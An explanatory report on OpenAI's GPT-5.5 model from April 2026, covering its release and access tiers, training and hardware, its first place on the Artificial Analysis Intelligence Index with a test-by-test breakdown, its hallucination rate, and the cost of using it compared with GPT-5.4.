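# GPT-5.5: OpenAI's April 2026 Model and Its First Place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

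## What did OpenAI release in April 2026?

OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. GPT-5.5 is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce writing, computer code and other output on request. OpenAI marketed it mainly for work such as writing and debugging software, researching online, building spreadsheets and operating other programs. Within two days, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked it first on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations, slightly ahead of the best models then publicly available from Anthropic and Google.

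### Some terms

Language models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Developers pay by the token. Every model has a context window, the number of tokens it can process at once, including the request, any attached files and the conversation so far. A window of one million tokens holds around 750,000 words, more than *War and Peace*.

The size of a context window limits how much text the model can take in, but it is a poor guide to how well the model uses that text. GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, already accepted a million tokens. One test hides eight items in a long text and checks whether the model can retrieve the right ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and 36.6% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens.

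Reasoning models produce intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the reasoning effort setting controls how much they produce. OpenAI's settings are non-reasoning, low, medium, high and xhigh, and Anthropic has one more above xhigh, called max. Higher effort takes more time and tokens and can change the results a great deal, so a benchmark score means little without its effort level. On Tau2-bench Telecom, a simulation of customer-service work, GPT-5.4 scored 98.9% at xhigh and 64.3% with reasoning switched off.

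In an agentic task, the model takes many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands), to reach a goal. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies it with tools, files and instructions, carries out the actions the model specifies, and feeds back the results. OpenAI's harness for coding and other computer work is Codex, and Anthropic's is Claude Code. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in a pre-launch interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that "it's no longer just about the model. It's about the harness." Brockman has a product to sell, but the harness does affect test results, and the same model can do better or worse depending on which one the tester uses.

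OpenAI previously also used the name Codex for a separate line of programming models. With GPT-5.4, it added the coding abilities of the last of these, GPT-5.3-Codex, to its main line. GPT-5.5 also combined the two, so one model served both the chatbot and the coding product.

### Who got it, and when

OpenAI released two models on April 23, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT as GPT-5.5 Thinking on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. In Codex, it was available on those four plans plus Edu and the low-cost Go plan, with a context window of 400,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 Pro was available in ChatGPT only on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans.

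Free ChatGPT users, who made up most of the audience, got nothing that day. OpenAI told reporters it had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, according to Goldman (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*. By those figures, roughly one user in eighteen was paying.

Outside developers also had to wait. They use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI did not offer GPT-5.5 through the API at launch because, it said, API deployments "require different safeguards". Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported that the company still had to finish adding cybersecurity guardrails. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* described this as a meaningful delay for business customers. OpenAI released both versions through the API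 one day later, on April 24, with a window of one million tokens. The price per token was twice that of GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5, claims a "new class of intelligence"* (2026).

### Thinking, Pro and Instant

Three products eventually carried the GPT-5.5 name, and they differ in ways the names don't reveal.

GPT-5.5 Thinking is the same model as GPT-5.5. OpenAI added "Thinking" to the name in ChatGPT, and later in its own documents, to distinguish the model from the Instant version. Scores quoted for "GPT-5.5" normally refer to this model.

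OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests and safeguards, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as "the same underlying model" with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. A model can use more of it in sequence, by producing one longer chain of thought, which is roughly what a higher reasoning effort does. It can also use more in parallel, by making several attempts at the same question at once. Systems of this kind then typically select the best attempt or merge them. A wrong turn in one attempt need not spoil the others, and the user doesn't have to wait for one very long chain. The extra attempts still require more computation, and OpenAI charges six times as much per token for Pro as for standard GPT-5.5.

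OpenAI treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about Pro because both use the same underlying model. It tested Pro separately only where it judged that Pro's extra computation could change the risk.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on May 5. The company's announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), made it the new default for all ChatGPT users, including free ones, in place of GPT-5.3 Instant. (OpenAI never made a GPT-5.4 Instant.) The new default was not the model that had topped the index in April. It is weaker than GPT-5.5 Thinking, partly because OpenAI runs it at low reasoning effort to keep it quick. But when testers raised the effort to xhigh for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), Instant still fell short of Thinking on cybersecurity tasks and performed about as well as GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI attributed the gap to poor performance on long tasks.

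### How OpenAI made it

OpenAI's internal codename for the model was Spud. Brockman gave the fullest public account of what was new about it in his interview with Kantrowitz, but following that account requires some idea of how such models are trained. Developers first pre-train a network on a vast collection of text, which it learns to predict. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot about the world but is not yet very useful. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Finally, developers shape the model's behavior and make it pleasant to use.

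A developer can repeat the later training stages on one base and release several numbered models from it. A new base takes more work, and Brockman said Spud was a new base with "maybe two years worth of research" behind it. He expected the first release to be an early version of what the base could support, with more of each later stage to come. The Next Web called GPT-5.5 the first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. Brockman's remarks support the claim that the base is new but do not confirm the comparison with GPT-4.5, for which the outlet gave no source.

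OpenAI's system card describes the later stages of training only briefly, and nearly all of the description could apply to any recent OpenAI model. The company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought, and they learn to try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes. The training data came from the public internet, partners, users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI filtered it for quality, to reduce personal information and to keep out some harmful material.

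The hardware is better documented. OpenAI wrote that it designed GPT-5.5 for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems, trained it with them and serves it on them. Each system is a rack of 72 Blackwell-generation chips that work together as one large machine. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also told staff that the model had trained on Blackwell chips, according to Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Neither statement makes clear whether every stage of training, including the long pre-training run, took place on Blackwell chips.

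OpenAI also used its own products to make the model faster to serve. Its servers had been splitting the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks to spread the work across the chip's cores, but no fixed number suits every mix of long and short requests. Codex analyzed weeks of real traffic and wrote rules for dividing the work based on the incoming requests. OpenAI says this increased token generation speed by more than 20% and helped GPT-5.5 match GPT-5.4's time per token in real use.

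OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5's training omits the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network, the usual measure of a model's size), the architecture, and the amount of computation used. These are the details an engineer at a rival company would most like to know. Google was slightly more open about its competing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026) identifies it as a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for any given request.

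Two remarks hint, but don't confirm, that GPT-5.5 is bigger than GPT-5.4. OpenAI prefaced its claim about speed by saying that larger models are often slower to serve. When Kantrowitz asked Brockman what Spud would be able to do, Brockman mentioned "big model smell", slang for the feel of a large and capable model. Without the figures, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the improvement came from size and how much from better training.

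### The models around it

GPT-5.5 was one of many releases in spring 2026. Brockman acknowledged at the press briefing that there were so many that it was "probably getting hard to distinguish one from another".

| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Users of Google's products, as a preview |
| March 5 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | ChatGPT subscribers, Codex users and API developers |
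| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Some 50 selected organizations |
| April 16 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | The general public |
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Paying customers; API developers from April 24 |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant | OpenAI | All ChatGPT users |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Selected partners at first |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only seven weeks after GPT-5.4. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (Nolan, 2026) called the earlier launch a direct shot at Anthropic. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was OpenAI's chief rival for business customers.

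Most people could not use Anthropic's strongest model that April, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a program to repair critical software before attackers learn to exploit it. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but it had turned out to be extremely good at finding security flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to break into. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It said it had no plans for a general release.

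Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone else nine days later. It described the model as "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview and had experimented with limiting its hacking skills during training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the third model in most comparisons of the period, was the oldest. Google offered it to developers as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*, it accepts up to about a million tokens of text, images, video, audio and PDF files, and replies in text.

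At launch, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rivals that customers could buy, but not with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's first place therefore meant that it was the best model on general sale in late April.

GPT-5.5's lead was brief. On June 26, nine weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three successors, Sol, Terra and Luna. Terra, the middle model, roughly matched GPT-5.5 at half the price. OpenAI first restricted the series to selected partners because of its cybersecurity skills, and a general release followed in the summer, as Notebookcheck reported. Opus 4.7 also lost ground quickly. According to *Claude Opus 4.7* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, it ranked 3rd of 176 models on the group's capability index at release and has since slipped to 30th of 240. As of December 2026, the leading public models are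 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with Google's Gemini 4 close behind.

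## How did GPT-5.5 come first on the Artificial Analysis index?

Just before GPT-5.5 was released, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 57 points each. GPT-5.5 broke the tie with 60. *AI Benchmark Digest*, a daily list of new test results, gives the unrounded scores as 60.24 for GPT-5.5 and 57.28 for Opus 4.7 (Doroshenko, 2026). The index averages ten very different tests, and GPT-5.5 seems to have had the top score on only two of them.

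### Who runs the index

Artificial Analysis runs AI models through a common set of tests and publishes their scores, prices and speeds. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a study of how models lose value as better ones appear, uses Artificial Analysis data on 785 model versions from 64 developers.

Artificial Analysis is independent of the companies it ranks, but it sells research subscriptions, starting at $3,000 a quarter, and advertises that leading AI labs are among the subscribers. One of its investors is Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and entrepreneur, according to a disclosure in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

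OpenAI also let Artificial Analysis test GPT-5.5 at all five reasoning efforts before the release, so the firm could publish a full set of results on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). Such arrangements are a reason for some caution. Still, the firm ran the tests itself, and its report prominently included a result unfavorable to OpenAI, that GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers where its rivals more often declined to answer.

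### What version 4.0 measured

Artificial Analysis revises the index as its tests become too easy for the leading models. Version 4.0, in use from January to June 2026, dropped three popular tests on which those models had little room to improve. GPT-5.2, for instance, had reached 96.9% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Published tests are also vulnerable to contamination, in which the questions and answers end up in a model's training data and a high score partly reflects memory.

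The harder tests lowered the best scores from 73 points to about 50, VentureBeat reported. GPT-5.2 led the new version of the index in January with 51 points. GPT-5.5 scored 60 in April, nine points more than GPT-5.2 and three points more than the best models from Anthropic and Google.

Version 4.0 has four categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general. Each makes up 25% of the total.

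The agents category contains two tests. GDPval-AA uses 220 office tasks that OpenAI wrote with professionals from 44 occupations. The model gets a web browser and a command line, and must produce work an employee might hand in, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. In τ²-Bench Telecom, from the software company Sierra, the model plays a support agent for a phone company while a second language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if the problem is fixed by the end, for example if the customer's mobile data works again.

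The index tests coding with Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode. Terminal-Bench Hard has 44 tasks to complete in a terminal, including modernizing a program in the old language COBOL, installing Windows XP and playing the text adventure *Zork*. A task counts as solved only if the result passes every automatic check. In SciCode, the model writes Python programs to solve scientific problems one step at a time, and is given the scientific background for each step.

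Three tests cover scientific reasoning. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects at expert level. CritPt is the hardest of the three. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 unpublished problems, each about the size of a warm-up project a professor might give a new graduate student.

In the general category, AA-LCR tests reasoning over long texts, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering, and penalizes wrong answers.

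The index leaves out several abilities that customers may care about. Version 4.0 used only English text, so skill with images, speech or other languages did not raise a model's score.

On most of the tests, the score is the percentage of tasks the model gets right at the first attempt, averaged over several runs where the firm repeats the test. The total is a weighted average. AA-Omniscience enters it as two components, accuracy and hallucination rate, and VentureBeat gives the weight of each as 6.25%. A model that raised its accuracy on those questions from 50% to 66% would add one point to its total. To add three points this way, it would have to answer 48 more questions in every hundred correctly. A three-point rise therefore takes either a huge improvement on one test or moderate improvements on several.

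### GPT-5.5's results

The table gives GPT-5.5's results at xhigh effort, and those of other models where a direct comparison is possible. Opus 4.7 ran at max effort. Artificial Analysis has changed how it grades SciCode and Humanity's Last Exam since the launch, so the launch-day scores on those two may have differed slightly.

| Evaluation | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 1777 (Elo rating, April 29) | Opus 4.7: 1753; GPT-5.4: 1674; Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 1314 |
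| τ²-Bench Telecom | 7 points above GPT-5.4 | Best model: 98.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 60.6% | GPT-5.4: 57.6%; Opus 4.7 and Gemini no higher than that |
| SciCode | 55.8% | Gemini probably ahead |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 45.8% | Gemini probably ahead |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5% | Gemini probably ahead |
| CritPt | 27.1% | GPT-5.4: 23.4%; Opus 4.7 and Gemini no higher than that |
| AA-LCR | Behind only other OpenAI models | Opus 4.7 and Gemini lower |
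| IFBench | 75.9% | Grok 4.20, from xAI: 81.2% |
| AA-Omniscience | 20 (net score) | Gemini: 33; Opus 4.7: 26; GPT-5.4: about 6 |

The word "probably" in three rows marks an inference. Artificial Analysis wrote that GPT-5.5 came second to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on three evaluations but did not name them in its text. The rankings on the other seven evaluations are known, which leaves these three.

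Artificial Analysis announced that OpenAI led five "headline" evaluations. GPT-5.5 itself led Terminal-Bench Hard, GDPval-AA and APEX-Agents-AA, while a different OpenAI model led CritPt and AA-LCR. APEX-Agents-AA, a test of tasks from professional services that Artificial Analysis had only just begun to run, is not one of the ten evaluations in the index. GPT-5.5 scored 37.7% on it and GPT-5.4 scored 33.3%, but these results did not count towards their index totals.

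That leaves GPT-5.5 with first place on two of the ten evaluations. A model can have the highest average without winning many evaluations if it often places second or third. GPT-5.5 had few weak results, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a very weak one on GDPval-AA.

### Where the three points came from

Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5's largest gains over GPT-5.4 were 14 points on AA-Omniscience and 7 on τ²-Bench Telecom. How much these gains raised the total index score depends on each test's weight within its category.

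The full weights of the next version, 4.1, allow a fair estimate. In Artificial Analysis (2026), the announcement of that version, Terminal-Bench counts twice as much as SciCode, Humanity's Last Exam counts twice as much as GPQA Diamond or CritPt, and GDPval-AA makes up about three-fifths of the agents category. The estimate below assumes that version 4.0 divided those three categories in the same proportions. To convert the GDPval-AA Elo rating into a score from 0 to 100, the estimate uses the rule that Artificial Analysis applies to AA-Briefcase, a newer test of office work, which is to subtract 500 from the rating and divide by 2,000.

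| Evaluation | Gain over GPT-5.4 | Approximate weight | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 103 Elo points, or 5.2 on a 100-point scale | 15% | 0.8 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 7 points | 10% | 0.7 |
| AA-Omniscience | 14 points of net score | 12.5% | 0.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 3.0 points | 17% | 0.5 |
| CritPt | 3.7 points | 6% | 0.2 |

These add up to about 2.8 points, nearly all of the difference between 57 and 60, so the other five tests must have changed the total very little. Giving the two agent tests equal weight would move 0.1 or 0.2 points between the first two rows and barely change the sum.

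The 14-point gain on AA-Omniscience had only a small effect on the index because the net score runs from −100 to 100, and the index uses accuracy and hallucination rate separately instead of that score. GPT-5.4's net score of about 6 would fit, for example, an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 88%. GPT-5.5 reached 57% and 86%. On those figures, accuracy would have risen by seven points and the hallucination rate fallen by two. With a weight of one sixteenth each, these changes would add 0.56 points to the index. Artificial Analysis also attributed the gain mostly to knowledge, with a modest improvement in hallucination.

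The 7 points on τ²-Bench Telecom are less impressive than their effect on the total suggests, because GPT-5.5 was catching up on a task that much weaker models could already do. GLM-4.7-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the best score on that test, 98.8%, but stood 189th of 1,064 in Doroshenko's overall ranking. When a model ranked that low can get the top score, the test no longer separates the strongest models from the rest.

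The gain on Terminal-Bench Hard is also small in absolute terms. Each model tries the test's 44 tasks three times, for a total of 132 attempts. GPT-5.5's 60.6% corresponds to 80 successes, and GPT-5.4's 57.6% to 76. The four additional successes added about half a point to GPT-5.5's index score.

GPT-5.5's leads over Gemini and Opus 4.7 came from different tests. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5 gained about 3.4 points on Gemini from GDPval-AA alone, which is more than its entire lead, so Gemini was level or slightly ahead on the other nine tests combined. Against Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 gained only about 0.2 points from GDPval-AA and did worse on AA-Omniscience. Its lead came from the remaining eight tests, where it must have been more than five index points better in total.

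### Reading the Elo gaps on GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA has no answer key, because there is no single correct slide deck. Artificial Analysis instead gives two models the same task and has a third model judge which result is better, without knowing who made which. From many such contests it computes Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. Only the gap between two ratings matters. If one model is *d* points above another, its expected share of wins, counting a tie as half a win, is

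1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

At launch, GPT-5.5 scored 1785, about 30 points above Opus 4.7. With *d* = 30, the formula gives GPT-5.5 an expected win rate of 54% against Opus, a difference that an office using both would have trouble noticing. The expected win rate rises to 64% against GPT-5.4, which was roughly 100 points behind, and 94% against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was about 470 points behind.

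Even the 54% is uncertain. Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* listed GPT-5.5 at 1777, with a margin of error from 1746 to 1812, and Opus 4.7 at 1753, with a margin from 1712 to 1793. These ranges mostly overlap, so the two models are effectively tied on this test. Gemini was clearly behind both, since the top of its range was 1341.

GPT-5.5's score here depended heavily on reasoning effort. It got 1777 points at xhigh, 1655 at medium and 1447 at low. With reasoning off it got 1317, still level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Opus 4.7 depended on reasoning much less. With reasoning off and effort set to high, it got 1694, more than GPT-5.5 at medium.

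OpenAI wrote and published the tasks, so its engineers could have known better than anyone what scores well on them. Any advantage this gave GPT-5.5 was not enough for it to pull clearly ahead of Opus 4.7. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, could also have been biased, since language models may favor text that resembles their own. But that bias would have helped Google's model, which lost badly. These results don't rule out a subtler preference, such as for longer or more polished documents. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the single judge with a panel of models from different developers.

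GDPval-AA compares models only with one another, while OpenAI's own GDPval percentages compare them with human professionals. Scores from one cannot be converted into scores on the other.

### What an 86% hallucination rate means

GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, the highest Artificial Analysis had recorded on that test. It also had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Opus 4.7. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

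GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate measures how often the model guesses when it does not have the right answer. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers, partly wrong answers and refusals to answer. Many people took the figure to mean that GPT-5.5 makes things up 86% of the time, but the model answered 57% of the questions correctly. Specialist publications have also misdescribed the rate. In January, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defined it as wrong answers divided by all answers, then reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for the same model, which would add up to more than 100% of its answers.

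Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 gets 57 right. Of the other 43, it answers 37 (86%) wrongly and declines or gives a partial answer on 6. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so GPT-5.5 scores 57 − 37 = 20.

The same relation gives the share of right answers, *a*, for GPT-5.5's rivals. Opus 4.7 has a net score of 26 and a hallucination rate of 36%, so *a* − 0.36 × (1 − *a*) = 0.26, and *a* is about 0.46. The table gives rounded figures for all three models.

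| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 46 | 20 | 35 | 26 |

Compared with Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 gives 11 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. It comes out ahead of Opus as long as a wrong answer does less than about two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. If someone checks every answer anyway, an extra wrong one does little harm. A lawyer looking for a precedent is unlikely to find the extra right answers worth the extra mistakes. The tradeoff is much worse against Gemini, with about 2 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones.

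The questions are also deliberately hard, and the model has to answer them from memory, so the result does not imply 37 errors in every 100 ordinary requests, especially when the model can search the web. But the tendency behind the number does carry over to ordinary use. When GPT-5.5 did not know the answer, it usually answered anyway, so users could not assume an answer was sound just because the model had given one.

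This tendency lowered GPT-5.5's index score considerably. Accuracy and the absence of hallucination each count for a sixteenth of the index. GPT-5.5 scored 57 on the first and 14 on the second, which together added 4.4 points to its total. Opus 4.7 got 6.9 points and Gemini 6.6. If GPT-5.5 had kept its accuracy and declined to answer as readily as Opus 4.7, its total would have been above 63 and its lead would have doubled.

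In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark but had a higher hallucination rate.

### How much is a three-point lead?

Artificial Analysis estimates that the index has a 95% confidence interval of less than one point either way, based on more than ten repeated runs of some models. If the errors in two scores are independent, the difference between the scores has a margin of error of up to about 1.4 points. GPT-5.5's lead of 2.96 points is about twice that, so it would almost certainly have come first again if the firm had rerun all the tests.

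That margin covers only random variation between repeated runs, not the choice of tests, which matters more. By the estimate above, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would be about level without GDPval-AA. Giving agent tests more weight widens the gap. Artificial Analysis did that in June with version 4.1, which also had several harder tests, and GPT-5.5 then led Gemini by nine points, 55 to 46, though neither model had changed.

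The choice of tests would hardly matter if they all measured the same underlying ability, and there is decent evidence for a weak form of this claim. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which used the index as its measure of capability, compared it with other measures across 20 models and found rank correlations from 0.75 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. The highest were with GPQA Diamond, which was itself part of the index, and the Coding Index, which Artificial Analysis also produces, so neither is an independent check. The lowest was with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Even a high correlation across 20 models of very different strength doesn't establish the order of the top three, because those models could swap places with little effect on the correlation.

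Other work suggests that the tests measure several abilities. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined which scores rise and fall together across models on twelve of the firm's benchmarks. In a three-factor solution, Terminal-Bench Hard and AA-Omniscience were associated mostly with the first factor, and SciCode and AA-LCR with the second. The third reflected almost only CritPt, the research physics test. If research physics is largely a separate skill, a physicist can't choose a model from an average that mixes it with customer service and spreadsheet work. The study also notes that Artificial Analysis built or selected three of the twelve benchmarks and ran all of them. That keeps conditions equal for every model, but any quirk in the firm's methods affects the whole index.

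Readers cannot tell from the total why a model leads. Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher, treats the index only as a broad check because training data, reasoning effort and tools can all affect a score, as can the model's design.

When GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that comparing models by one number has made no sense since 2024, calling this "a hill that I will die on." Scores rise with reasoning effort, so each model has a curve of scores. On this view, the useful comparison is how much intelligence a model delivers per token or per dollar.

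The launch results support Brown's view surprisingly well. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 scored 57 on the index, the same as Opus 4.7 at max. Raising the effort to xhigh added the three points that put it in first place. A customer who ran it at medium to save money was using a model that tied for second place, though it cost about a quarter as much as Opus to run through the tests. Brown's measure also suits OpenAI, which had just raised its price per token and was telling customers that the model needed fewer tokens. It suits Google even better, since Gemini also scored 57 and cost less to run than either model.

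The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major models, agreed that cost and speed matter but thought the single number was still meaningful. Some tasks require a minimum level of capability, and a model below it will fail however cheap its tokens are and however many it uses. Success at those tasks depends on the most a model can do regardless of cost, which a score at the highest effort roughly measures.

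Both are right about different purchases. A company that handles a million routine support requests should look at Brown's curve, because many models can do the job and it can buy the cheapest adequate one. For someone with a problem that no model has yet solved, the best performance any model can reach matters, and individual tests show that better than the average does. When version 4.0 of the index appeared in January, several models had failed to solve a single CritPt problem, and GPT-5.2 led with under 12%. GPT-5.5 reached 27% in April. That is a real change in what a physicist could hand to a model, but CritPt contributed perhaps a quarter of a point to GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4.

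## Did GPT-5.5 cost more to use than GPT-5.4?

GPT-5.5 cost more to use than GPT-5.4 for almost everyone who kept the same settings. OpenAI doubled the price per token, and GPT-5.5 offset only part of the increase by producing fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis paid about 20% more to run its index on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4, while developers on one large platform paid 49% to 92% more per token. A customer who was happy with GPT-5.4's performance could still save money by running GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which matched GPT-5.4's top score for less than half the cost.

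### The price list

Developers pay one price for input, the text they send, and a higher price for output, the text the model produces. Output includes the chain of thought, so a one-line answer can cost as much as an essay if the model reasons at length first. The OpenAI prices in this table come from *GPT-5.5* and *GPT-5.5 Pro*, two pages of OpenAI's developer documentation.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
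|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $30 | $180 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 | $25 |

Pro customers escaped the increase, since GPT-5.4 Pro had also cost $30 and $180.

Token prices for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are hard to compare directly because OpenAI and Anthropic split text into tokens differently. Anthropic had just changed its method and acknowledged that the same text could now produce up to 35% more tokens. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) treats this as a hidden price increase of up to 35%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 split text in much the same way, so the doubling of the token price between them was a real increase.

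OpenAI charges $0.50 per million tokens for cached input, a tenth of the normal input price. The discount applies to the repeated text when a request begins the same way as a recent one, because the servers can reuse some of their earlier work. It matters most in agentic tasks, where the harness resends the conversation so far at every step.

Customers who can wait pay half the standard rate by using Batch, for jobs sent in bulk and collected later, or Flex, for requests that can tolerate delays. Priority costs 2.5 times the standard rate, or $12.50 and $75 per million input and output tokens. In Codex, Fast mode generated tokens 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the cost. According to Kan and his coauthors, Priority comes with a concrete guarantee, such as more than 50 tokens a second at least 99% of the time, while fast modes offer only a rough speedup. OpenAI renamed Priority "Fast mode"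 on July 30, which makes the distinction harder to follow.

If a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI charges double the standard input rate and 1.5 times the standard output rate for the full session. Without caching, a prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $1.36 and a prompt of 273,000 costs $2.73. A customer who fills the million-token window pays about $10 for input alone. OpenAI also adds 10% for customers who need their data processed in a particular region.

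### Why fewer tokens only partly made up for it

Artificial Analysis reported at launch that, at xhigh effort, GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.4 to complete the index. Each output token cost twice as much, so the output cost about 1.2 times as much in total (2 × 0.6), which matches the increase of about 20% in the firm's total bill.

The sum works only if output makes up nearly all of the bill. The price of input doubled too, and a model can't shorten the documents that a customer sends it. If *s* is the share of the old GPT-5.4 bill that went on output, and *r* is the number of output tokens GPT-5.5 uses for each one GPT-5.4 used, then with the same input the new bill is

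2 × (1 − *s* + *s* × *r*)

times the old one.

Suppose a lawyer sends 100,000 tokens of contracts and wants a 1,000-token summary. With GPT-5.4, the input costs 25 cents and the output 1.5 cents, a total of 26.5 cents. If GPT-5.5 uses only 600 tokens for the same summary, the input costs 50 cents and the output 1.8 cents. The total is 51.8 cents, nearly twice as much, even with 40% fewer output tokens.

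The next table applies the formula to several kinds of work, assuming 40% less output for each. The second row is based on the mix Artificial Analysis uses to calculate an average price: seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output.

| Kind of work | Share of the GPT-5.4 bill from output | GPT-5.5 bill compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning from a short question | Nearly 100% | 1.2 times |
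| Artificial Analysis's standard mix | 69% | 1.45 times |
| Equal spending on input and output | 50% | 1.6 times |
| Short summary of long contracts | 6% | 1.95 times |

GPT-5.5 would be cheaper than GPT-5.4 on the same input only if it used less than half as many output tokens, and it would have to use even fewer unless the input cost almost nothing.

The index includes agent tests that require a lot of input, so an increase of only 20% is slightly surprising. This may be because GPT-5.5 finished some tasks in fewer steps. Each step sends the conversation back to the model, so taking fewer steps uses less input as well as less output.

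### What happened to real bills

Benchmarks contain more hard problems than ordinary traffic does, and a model has more reasoning to cut on hard problems. *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) examined real traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. For customers who had used GPT-5.4 more than any other model and then switched to GPT-5.5, the study compared requests from April 21 to 23, just before the release, with those from April 25 to 28.

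| Prompt length, in tokens | Median answer from GPT-5.4, in tokens | Median answer from GPT-5.5, in tokens | Change in cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 121 | 129 | +92% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 140 | 213 | +69% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 211 | 143 | +51% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 185 | 150 | +62% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | 188 | 136 | +49% |
| Over 128,000 | 215 | 143 | +85% |

Answers became 19% to 34% shorter when the prompt was longer than 10,000 tokens. With shorter prompts, answers stayed about the same length or grew. Summerville concludes that, for long prompts, the shorter answers offset part of the price increase.

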